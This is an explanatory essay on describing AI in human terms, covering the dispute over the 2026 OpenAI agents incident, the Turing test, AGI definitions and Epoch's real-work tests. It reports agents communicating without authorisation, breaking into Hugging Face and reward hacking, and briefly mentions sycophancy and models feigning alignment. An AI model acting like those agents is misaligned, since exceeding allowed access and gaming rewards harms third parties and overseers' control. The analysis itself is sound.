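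This is less surprising given how the model learned. Someone who has just been insulted will probably write something different from someone who has just been thanked, so keeping track of emotions helps a system trained to predict sentences. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) adds that later training pushes the model to act like a character with human characteristics. The company considers it natural for the model to develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology.

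A forum summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, reports that these patterns directly influence the model's decisions and how well it performs tasks, but that this does not mean the model feels anything. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes another line of the company's research, which identified patterns of activity that control character traits.

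The patterns' influence on behaviour matters more than their presence. A model that printed "I'm getting anxious" might only be repeating a common phrase. If a pattern associated with anxiety changes what the model does next, "anxious" refers to something researchers can find and measure, and the word may help them predict the model's behaviour. Whether anything feels anxious is a separate question. A novelist can use an understanding of grief to decide what a widow does in the next chapter without grieving while writing it.

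### The "civilizations" dispute

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated with one another without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The rise and fall of agent civilizations*, described these events as the history of three successive civilizations. He compared one coordinating agent to Philip of Macedon and another to Alexander the Great. In his telling, agents became "giddy with excitement", sacrificed themselves for the group and died. He also speculated about how long a frustrating stretch had felt to an agent.

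Anil Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading". *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprinted the core of Seth's argument and endorsed it. Seth wrote that the agents cannot feel time pass because they experience nothing, and cannot die because they were never alive. He also rejected milder terms, such as "assumed", "discovered" and "figure out". He thought such language would distract people from OpenAI's poor precautions, make them misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights.

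Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the essay was well written and saw that as part of the problem. It reminded him of Hofstadter's complaint that another writer mixed good ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that readers could not separate them.

A day before the essay appeared, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh raised a related objection in reply to Yudkowsky's claim that the agents showed self-sacrificing and altruistic behaviour. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, quotes her asking AI safety researchers to stay rigorous and to drop "loaded language" such as "suicide" when they describe an agent shutting down. The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, pointed out that neither official report on the incident used the word "civilizations". OpenAI's own investigation attributed the incident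 to extreme persistence, unauthorised communication and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes an addendum in which Patel defended himself. He said he would not hesitate to call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization, and that he saw no value in avoiding words for intention and motivation if the behaviour made no sense without them.

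Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He thought people who regard these systems as mere tools would expect them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon agreed and wrote that picturing "guys living in computers" would probably prepare people better for the future.

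One commentator attributed the disagreement to company culture, saying that Google treats AI as a normal technology and Anthropic treats it as a kind of person. Hurley found that this explanation didn't fit, because Shevlin and Kasirzadeh both work at Google DeepMind. OpenAI is divided too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says the temptation to use human terms is understandable but maintains that the technology is a tool.

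Several critics worried mainly about blame. The economist Christian Catalini argued that talk of what the agents wanted distracts from the companies' incentive to neglect security to stay ahead. Goedecke replied that if overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, nobody would need to prove the interns were mindless before blaming the company. He is right that whether the agents have minds and whether the company is to blame are logically separate questions. But Olson's point is about attention, and a reader absorbed in the story of Philip and Alexander may well forget to ask who was supposed to be supervising them. Only experiments on wording can determine how often that happens.

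### Wanting and feeling

The phrases in dispute make very different claims, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Phrase | What it claims | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents "discovered" something | They gained information and used it | See whether their later actions depended on the information |
| They "wanted" the answers | They kept choosing actions that led towards the answers | Block one route and see whether they look for another |
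| They "sacrificed themselves" | They gave up their own chance of success in order to help others | See whether they still do it when no other agent could benefit |
| They were "giddy with excitement" | They wrote excitedly, or they felt excited | Read their messages for the writing; the feeling has no accepted test |
| The work "felt like" a week | They experienced time passing | No accepted test |

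Seth rejected all of these. His objection is convincing for claims about experience, because Patel's only evidence was what the agents wrote, and a system trained on human text would write excitedly about a breakthrough whether or not it felt anything. The objection is much weaker for "discovered", because Seth has described AI systems as arguably intelligent already, and it is hard to see what that could mean if they never figure anything out.

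He also compared agents following their code to water running downhill. Anyone can predict where water will go by looking at the slope. But nobody wrote code telling the agents to attack Hugging Face, and knowing that they were software would not have helped anyone predict that they would.

Patel's defence has the opposite problem. It supports words for intention, motivation and collaboration, but in his essay he also attributed excitement and the experience of time to the agents. He could have described everything they did without either.

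Goedecke distinguishes wanting from feeling more carefully. He notes that people say Amazon "wants" something even if no employee has that desire, and that Hamlet wants justice though he is only words on a page. In this usage, "the agent wanted the answers" means only that it behaved as a conscious person with that desire would. Goedecke adds that nobody has shown that AIs are not conscious, and that Seth's theory, which ties consciousness to life, gives reasons to doubt that they are but doesn't settle the question.

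Shevlin questions whether behaviour and feeling are as separate as this suggests. According to the Conspicuous Cognition Podcast, he argues that many sceptics assume consciousness is something deep, distinct both from a system's behaviour and from how we are inclined to interpret it. He thinks this assumption is harder to defend than it looks, and calls the result "behaviourism's revenge". Even if he is right, an excited message would be poor evidence of excitement, because the agents learned to write from people who were often excited.

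### Whether human terms predict better

Goedecke argues mainly on practical grounds that treating AIs as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as "stochastic parrots", systems that only recombine the text they have seen. In his examples, some of the agents let others persuade them to give up their own chances for the common good. The agents also worked on tasks that benefited only the group, divided into planners and executors, and sometimes argued or refused to cooperate. He thinks the human-like view explains all four behaviours, while its opponents need a new theory for each.

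All four had already happened when he made the list, and it is easier to explain a known result than to predict an unknown one. Goedecke's example of a prediction made in advance is *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky. In it, Yudkowsky asks how a society of highly rational people could defend itself in a war if each of them would prefer that somebody else did the fighting. He answers that they could agree to be bound by rules that leave everyone better off, even though some will die. The essay strikingly anticipates self-sacrifice for a group, but its argument relies on the people being more rational than people usually are, and it doesn't cover machines learning from human text. If anything, it supports using the intentional stance, which assumes rationality, more than it supports the human analogy.

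Omohundro's 2008 prediction that capable agents would acquire resources has the same limitation, since it did not depend on agents resembling people. Goedecke did predict in 2025 that models trained on human text would tend to act in human-like ways, but that prediction was very broad. People cooperate, quarrel, cheat and refuse orders, so almost anything a group of agents did would have matched some human behaviour.

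The work on stories provides a better test. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues recommended training on positive AI characters because of their theory about personas, and in May, Kutasov and colleagues reported that training on stories about such characters improved behaviour. The prediction could have failed, but the test is not fully independent, because both groups were studying Anthropic's models and may have known about each other's early results.

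The newsletter Contraptions, in a piece written with AI assistance, objects that a good story can be made to fit any evidence. For example, the agents had formed a mistaken theory about how OpenAI would grade their answers. One influential commentator argued that a well-designed test would have been graded that way, which turned even the mistake into evidence of sophisticated reasoning. The piece suggests other explanations for the agents' cooperation, such as a general habit of being helpful or the imitation of roles. Goedecke anticipates such explanations in a footnote, where he says he thinks that anyone who explains the agents' behaviour by their training on human content has already accepted the human-like view.

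This makes part of the dispute about wording. Seth and Goedecke could agree that the agents cooperated because they had learned patterns of cooperation from human text, and still disagree about whether to call that human-like. Finding a difference beyond wording requires asking how the agents would behave under new conditions. Contraptions proposes changing what an agent writes to itself while keeping everything else as similar as possible. If an agent that has written "my peers need this" acts differently from one that has written "working on it", the social language is helping to control its behaviour, but if both act the same, the language has no effect.

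The agents' logs were so long that the independent investigators used AI models to analyse them. According to Contraptions, the investigators warned that these models often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose log they were reading, which may have made the agents look more coordinated than they were. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) adds that the message board looked like people talking partly because language models communicate in English, whatever happens inside them.

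### Where the human analogy fails

Death is the clearest case, because a person who dies for a group can't be restarted. An agent is one run of a model that may be running in thousands of other copies, and an agent that took a risk for the others was giving up its chance of completing its task. That may still be worrying, since a group whose members accept such losses can be hard to stop. But someone who reasons from human soldiers would expect the agents to fear death and need courage, and would try to frighten them, which might have no effect.

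The analogy also fails to predict some mistakes. Ibrahim and Cheng cite work by McCoy and colleagues showing that language models, including OpenAI's o1, are affected by how common a task or an answer is in ordinary text. A model may decode a simple cipher when the hidden message is a likely sentence but fail when it is an unlikely one, even though the rule is the same. A person applying the rule letter by letter would hardly notice the difference. Another study they cite found that examples made of random text fragments could improve a model's answers as much as examples of step-by-step reasoning. A teacher would not expect the same of a human student.

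Some people therefore prefer to compare AI with something other than a person. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called his September 2026 essay on the risks of AI "An Alien Mind", and Mowshowitz (2026) discusses his warnings in a piece of the same title. The phrase usefully counters the idea of AIs as "guys living in computers", but it leaves unclear which human expectations to give up. AI systems are also trained on much of what people have written, which an alien probably wouldn't have read.

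Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, looks for an explanation in the group of agents. Minsky argued in 1986 that intelligence emerges when many simple, mindless processes combine in the right way. He called these processes agents, long before the word took on its current meaning. On that view, the group could do things that no member planned or understood, much as an ant colony finds a short route to food. Describing what each agent wanted would then leave out the most important part of the explanation.

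### Research that starts from human assumptions

Ibrahim and Cheng object to human terms because they think the terms bring assumptions that limit what researchers try. To measure how common the terms are, they ran their test of whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" on sentences from 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024. The share of abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fitted better rose from 34 to 40 per cent. The paper's chart shows lower figures, on a scale that stops at 30 per cent, so the rise is more dependable than the exact level. In a separate collection of 41,836 abstracts on language technology, the share rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022. It was highest in research on ethics, dialogue and the inner workings of models, and lowest in older fields such as syntax.

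These figures show that the wording is common, but not that it has hindered researchers. To argue that it has, Ibrahim and Cheng rely on examples from five areas of research, including testing, where they criticise the use of exams written for people. Their example from training is step-by-step reasoning. Researchers found that models solve harder problems if they first write out their reasoning, as a student might, and most later work kept the reasoning in words. Hao and colleagues (2025) instead let a model feed its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into words at each step. A researcher who thinks of reasoning as talking to oneself might never try this.

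But people can read written reasoning, an advantage separate from how well a model performs. Investigators could reconstruct much of the Hugging Face incident because the agents had recorded in English what they were doing. If models reasoned only in numbers, their logs would contain fewer misleading human phrases, but people would also have much less to check.

A second example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The term suggests a weakness of character, and therefore remedies that might work on a person, such as telling the model to be more independent. Ibrahim and Cheng would rather study it as a feature of language, in which a reply follows the wording of the question too closely. Similarly, "hallucination" makes a false answer sound like a malfunction of the senses, although the model produces true and false answers in the same way.

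They also question how researchers look for signs that a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Expressions of discomfort might reveal something about the model's internal state, or they might just be a habit it acquired because developers trained it to sound human. Research on emotion representations could help tell these apart, since it examines the model's activations as well as its words.

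Ibrahim and Cheng do not want researchers to abandon human terms. They accept that comparisons with people led to useful methods, such as step-by-step reasoning, and that some human framing may be inevitable for systems trained on human writing. Their position is therefore closer to that of Marks and colleagues than their title suggests. Both groups also think that training a model to have one human-like trait can bring others with it. For example, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models trained to be warm became less accurate. Marks and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the character carefully. Ibrahim and Cheng want more work on methods that don't use a character at all, such as detailed specifications for each role a system plays, or engineering techniques that keep a machine's output within fixed limits.

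## Whether tests of AI progress measure ability or resemblance to people

Ibrahim and Cheng criticize researchers for testing language models with exams written for people. A test designed around people can overstate a machine's ability because the machine seems human, or fail to detect an ability because the machine works differently. Turing's imitation game is the best-known test that rewards seeming human, and by 2025 language models could win it.

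### The 2025 Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They ran the game with three parties, as Turing had proposed:

1. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with two witnesses at once on a split screen. One witness was a person and the other an AI system.
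2. Both witnesses tried to convince the interrogator that they were human.
3. After five minutes, the interrogator decided which one was the human and gave a reason.

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time. Across 1,023 games, the results were:

| AI witness | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
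| Llama 3.1 without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

Both versions of GPT-4.5 had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona version also had to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, rarely writes more than five words and leaves out full stops. According to the instructions, this character does not have "expansive world knowledge" and should not pretend to have it.

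The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model more capable. If anything, the persona required the model to hide what it knew. GPT-4o can write software, yet it did no better than ELIZA, the keyword-matching program from 1966. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI.

Interrogators rarely tried to find out what the witnesses could do. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness human for not knowing something any AI should know. Turing expected a machine to fake arithmetic mistakes to pass as human, but a machine now has to fake ignorance of most subjects.

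Jones and Bergen accept that the Turing test measures "humanlikeness" and not intelligence directly. They deny that the models won only through simple tricks, because in every game the machine had to seem more human than a real person. They have a point, since staying in character takes some skill, and GPT-4.5 did better than Llama with the same persona. But the typical game lasted only eight messages, which is too short to test much else.

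They also considered whether the credit should go to the people who wrote the persona. They thought this made no real difference, because developers could train a model to behave that way by default. Developers can do this, but that means they can largely decide whether a capable model passes the test, without changing its other abilities.

### How human standards can hide ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the opposite mistake in 2008. He argued that people picture intelligence as a scale from the village idiot to Einstein because they mostly compare people with each other. On a scale that also had room for mice, chimpanzees and machines far beyond any human, the village idiot and Einstein would be almost at the same point.

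If he is right, people will misjudge the speed of AI progress. They will see little change while a machine improves from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee, because it will seem stupid throughout. The machine will then cross the short human part of the scale and appear to jump from idiot to genius.

The time machines take to cross the human range has varied widely. Chess programs took decades to get from weak amateur play to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaGo Zero took days to get from random moves to playing Go far better than the best humans. Yudkowsky's picture is a good warning against treating the best human as the upper limit, but it doesn't show how quickly a machine will pass through the human range. It also represents intelligence as a single line, which has turned out to fit language models poorly.

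Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, examine how human standards affect individual tests. They distinguish competence, what a system could do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does when tested. A nervous student, for example, may know the material and still fail the exam. Researchers readily accept that a language model can pass a test without being competent, but are much slower to consider that a competent model might fail one.

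One of their examples concerns grammar. Suppose that researchers want to know whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects:

1. They show it two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask it to reply with the number of the better one. The model may get this wrong.
2. They then skip the question and look at the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. If the correct sentence gets the higher probability, the model has picked up the rule.

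Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods and found that models often did better on the second. The direct question also requires the model to judge a sentence and report its verdict. That skill has little to do with following the rule, and many people who use the right verb would struggle to explain why.

Comparisons with people can also be unfair because people and models get different help. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

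Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, dismissing a model's success because it did not use a human method. If a model has learned a general way to add numbers, it can add, even if no person does it that way. A model that had only memorised a list of sums could not add, because it would fail on sums missing from the list. Examining a model's method is still useful when it helps to predict such failures. For example, a network trained to recognise skin cancer did very well, partly because photographs of malignant spots more often included a ruler. Objecting to its reliance on rulers isn't chauvinism, because that method would fail in any clinic that photographed patients without them.

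Almost any failure can be blamed on something other than a lack of competence. In one kind of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the model has to change MNO the same way, to MNQ. Language models matched people on such puzzles but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models were bad at without a tool.

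Either way, the model has failed someone who needs the puzzle solved, but the reason it failed matters for predicting what happens next. If counting is the only obstacle, a counting tool should fix the problem at once, and the low score understates how close the model is to success. The tool will not help if the model cannot reason by analogy.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, a comment in *Nature* applied this kind of reasoning to AI as a whole. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models are already AGI. They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. People credit each other with general intelligence on the basis of behaviour alone, and Chen and colleagues thought machines should be judged the same way.

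According to Johnson, writing for their university, they sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what the Turing test requires. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and thought it unfair to demand the third because very few people reach it.

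They also argued that general intelligence does not require perfection, autonomy or a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the comment at length. Daniel Story, one of several philosophers who replied to the post, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric bias when critics ask for motor control, which humans have. This is a serious inconsistency. They could answer that controlling a body is not a cognitive task, but they would then have to say where the cognitive part of a task like surgery ends.

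Tim Maudlin objected to relying on behaviour at all. In principle, an enormous look-up table could contain a good reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He compared the problem to buying apples. A glance is normally enough to recognise one, but a shopper who knows that somebody has been making convincing fakes should check more carefully.

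Maudlin's table shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence in his sense. It is less useful for judging real systems because, as he accepts, a table that size would not fit in the visible universe. A model small enough to run in a data centre cannot have stored every answer, so it needs some way of handling questions it has never seen. The example is also limited because, like Searle's Chinese room, it is about understanding rather than capability.

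Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argued that people and language models should not be treated alike, because only the human mind is a mystery. Developers built the models to predict text, and he thinks this mechanism explains what they do without assuming any intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. But no machine could meet that standard, since everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. Knowing that developers trained a model to predict text also does not explain how it solved a particular geometry problem. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

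Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus base their objections more on evidence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the tests, so high scores are weak evidence of how models handle unfamiliar situations. They also cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. This is a difference in ability as well as method, because rating sources well includes knowing when to withhold judgment.

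Some of their other evidence has quickly become outdated. They gave little weight to AI's successes with open problems in mathematics, arguing that these came from recombining known techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure, an objection that doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

Other critics rejected the terms of the debate. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced the claim to functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do. *Turing cycles* (2026) objected that "human-level intelligence" is a mix of different abilities, so it makes little sense to ask whether a machine has it.

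In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro proposes a useful way to judge such replies. He asks sceptics to say in advance what result would change their minds, and to choose one that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mostly meet these requirements, because they ask for reliability in unfamiliar conditions, which researchers can test. Vannacci does not, because his standard rules out every machine.

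Gilestro also counts it as a warning sign when critics change their criteria after a machine meets them. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which mattered much less to the debate about intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. That change was reasonable, though, because people had assumed that playing great chess required general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it did not.

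### Three ways to measure AGI

Part of the disagreement comes from how AGI is defined. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was checked against several families of definitions and held only under one based on task performance. One researcher did all the scoring, so the exact results may not hold up, but they show how much the answer depends on what a definition counts as AGI.

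Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI* in 2023. It rates performance, meaning how well a system does a task, separately from generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do. There are five levels of performance above no AI at all:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
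| Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than about 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. A chess program can be superhuman and narrow, while Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of 2023 as emerging and general. According to Aguilera Briones, most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to the competent general level, which no public system had reached at the time.

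A separate scale covers autonomy. It ranges from a tool that a person fully controls, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that acts on its own. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it. Keeping the scales separate helps evaluators avoid treating independence as proof of intelligence, or judging a system weak because it waits for instructions.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*, published in 2025, count an AI as AGI if it is at least as versatile and skilled at thinking as a well-educated adult. They based their score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a catalogue of human abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results. It gives them ten domains:

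- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- processing images
- processing sounds
- speed

Each domain is worth 10 per cent, and the AGI score is the total. A model that got full marks in nine domains but could not store any new long-term memories would score 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. They found that models at the time were strong in areas that depend on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has released several stronger models since, so 57 per cent is a poor guide to how much progress remains.

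The newest framework is again from DeepMind. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties:

- Perception: taking in information through senses or sensors
- Generation: producing text, speech, movements or actions on a computer
- Attention: focusing on what matters
- Learning: gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching
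- Memory: storing information and finding it again
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- Metacognition: knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it
- Executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches
- Problem solving: finding solutions in a particular field
- Social cognition: interpreting social information and responding appropriately

They propose measuring them in three stages:

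1. Test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent group should check them.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. This provides the human baseline.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, and present the ten results as a profile.

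So far this is mainly a plan. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are still lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### Where the human yardstick comes back

All three frameworks are meant to measure what a system can do, not how it does it, but each relies on people to set the scale.

| | *Levels of AGI* | *A Definition of AGI* | DeepMind's 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
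| What it divides ability into | Tasks | Ten domains from human psychology | Ten faculties from human psychology |
| Who AI is compared with | Mostly adults with the relevant skill | A well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school |
| Result | A level | One percentage | Ten percentiles |

The choice of comparison group alone can change a model's rating. A model could know more contract law than 95 per cent of adults with a secondary education but less than most lawyers. It would look outstanding on DeepMind's 2026 scale but would not even rate as competent on the company's 2023 scale.

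Shane Legg helped to write both the 2026 framework and the 2007 definition of universal intelligence, which does not mention people. The move to human comparison is understandable, since universal intelligence cannot be calculated, while researchers with enough funding can test a thousand adults. But a list of human faculties leaves out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may have cognitive processes with no human equivalent and that some human processes may not matter for machines. Percentiles also cannot measure differences above the level of the best human, where Yudkowsky thought most of the scale lay.

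Tests of social cognition are the most likely to mix ability with resemblance to people. Working out that a colleague has misunderstood an email is a real ability, and a machine without it would do badly at most office work. Whether a system responds "appropriately" is harder to judge, because people may give higher marks to a warm manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate, so a test that rewarded warmth could rank a less accurate model higher. Burnell and colleagues partly guard against this by treating a system's usual way of communicating as a propensity, which they would measure separately from its abilities.

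Their rule that people and machines should take tests under the same conditions would have prevented the unfair comparison that Lampinen corrected. But the rule does not help when the same instructions are easier for one side to follow. For example, asking for the number of the better sentence makes a test barely harder for a person, but it can make a model fail.

Comparing AI with people still makes sense if the question is whether AI can take over work that people now do, but it is misleading to treat the result as a measure of intelligence in general.

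### Why jagged profiles have no single distance to human level

Human abilities tend to go together, and many exams depend on this. Someone who passes the bar exam can probably also read a lease and remember what a client said last week. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell points out that tests written for people make assumptions that may not hold for a language model, for example that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. Passing may therefore predict much less about a model's other abilities than about a person's.

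AI systems perform far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. One of Mitchell's examples is a school problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Researchers at Apple added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, which doesn't change the total of 190. They found that models did much worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

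Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. By that definition, he considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He writes that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts.

A system with a jagged profile has no single distance to human level. For example, it might outperform 99 per cent of people in nine of DeepMind's faculties but only 5 per cent in memory.

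| Way of summarising the profile | Result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten percentiles | 89.6 | Passed human level long ago |
| Number of faculties above the median | 9 out of 10 | Nearly there |
| Weakest faculty | 5 | Far below human level |

All three summaries are correct, and which one matters depends on the system's task. The average is a fair guide if the system answers unrelated questions, but the weakest score matters more if the system has to look after a patient for a month and cannot remember what happened the day before.

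Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this problem has no neutral solution. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, by the variety of goals a system can achieve and the variety of environments in which it can achieve them. Any single score therefore depends on how those goals and environments are weighted, as universal intelligence does, and equally reasonable weights could give a very different score. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses do not follow the pattern familiar from people.

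Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an absurd mistake, such as an image program confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and their mistakes might look just as absurd to a machine that didn't make them. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a system has the other abilities that usually accompany a high score in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against waiting for a stage at which AI seems roughly like a person overall, because AI could become extraordinarily capable without going through one.

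This argument does not rule out every ranking. A system that is better than another at everything ranks higher under any weighting. Similarly, a system that beat the median person in all ten of DeepMind's faculties would be above the median under any weighting of them. People could still disagree about whether the list was complete, but they would not need to agree on a formula for combining the results. A profile of ten results is therefore more informative than a total such as 57 per cent.

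The weights matter even when comparing AI systems with each other. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks this number down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record in mathematics with 170, but it scored lower in software engineering, 164 to 167. The overall ranking would have misled a company choosing a model to write its software.

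### AI models at Epoch's own work

Epoch has also given models its employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that standard tests favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models with those tests in mind. Epoch's own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, require a model to gather background information and use several tools. Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 such tasks in October 2026. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

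OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported scores for the same model of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI tests set unfamiliar puzzles that are easy for people and have been hard for machines. A model can therefore close one of the best-known gaps between people and machines and still fall short as a research assistant.

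Epoch published a new round in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. Two Claude models met the contractor standard for analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which limits how far anyone can rely on them to check such work.

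This test uses a human standard, but it has little to do with seeming human. Epoch grades the finished graphic or article, so a charming manner doesn't raise the score, and a model can use any method. That makes the test much better evidence of capability than the Turing test, at least for this kind of work.

Fable 5.2's average of 82 per cent measures the quality of its work, not the share of an employee's job it could do. If an article is mostly right but misses the main finding, noticing and fixing the error may take a person nearly as long as writing the article. But the score may understate what the model can do, because Epoch divided its work into tasks that suit people, and a quality score does not reflect finishing in minutes or producing fifty versions to choose from. The results also go out of date quickly. If the grading was equally strict in both rounds, Anthropic's best score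 rose by 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's did not change.

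## Whether human-like presentation makes people overrate AI, and what harm follows

Most people form their opinion of AI from a few conversations or from what they read, not by grading its work as carefully as Epoch does. Both sources tend to present AI in human terms, and critics have argued since the 1970s that this leads people to overrate it. Some blame the words used to describe AI, and others blame systems designed to seem human. The evidence for these two complaints is quite different.

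### Wishful mnemonics

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers labelled parts of their programs with words such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called these labels "wishful mnemonics". In programming, a mnemonic is a label that reminds the programmer what a piece of code is for. A researcher who labels code this way has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and is likely to mislead himself before anyone else. McDermott proposed renaming the code "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did some understanding.

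In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell argued that the habit had since spread from code to public statements. An IBM executive said Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. The lead researcher on AlphaGo said it was only towards the end of one game that the program "thought" it would win. Mitchell accepted that experts may use such words as shorthand, but thought the shorthand misleads the public and unconsciously affects how experts see their own systems.

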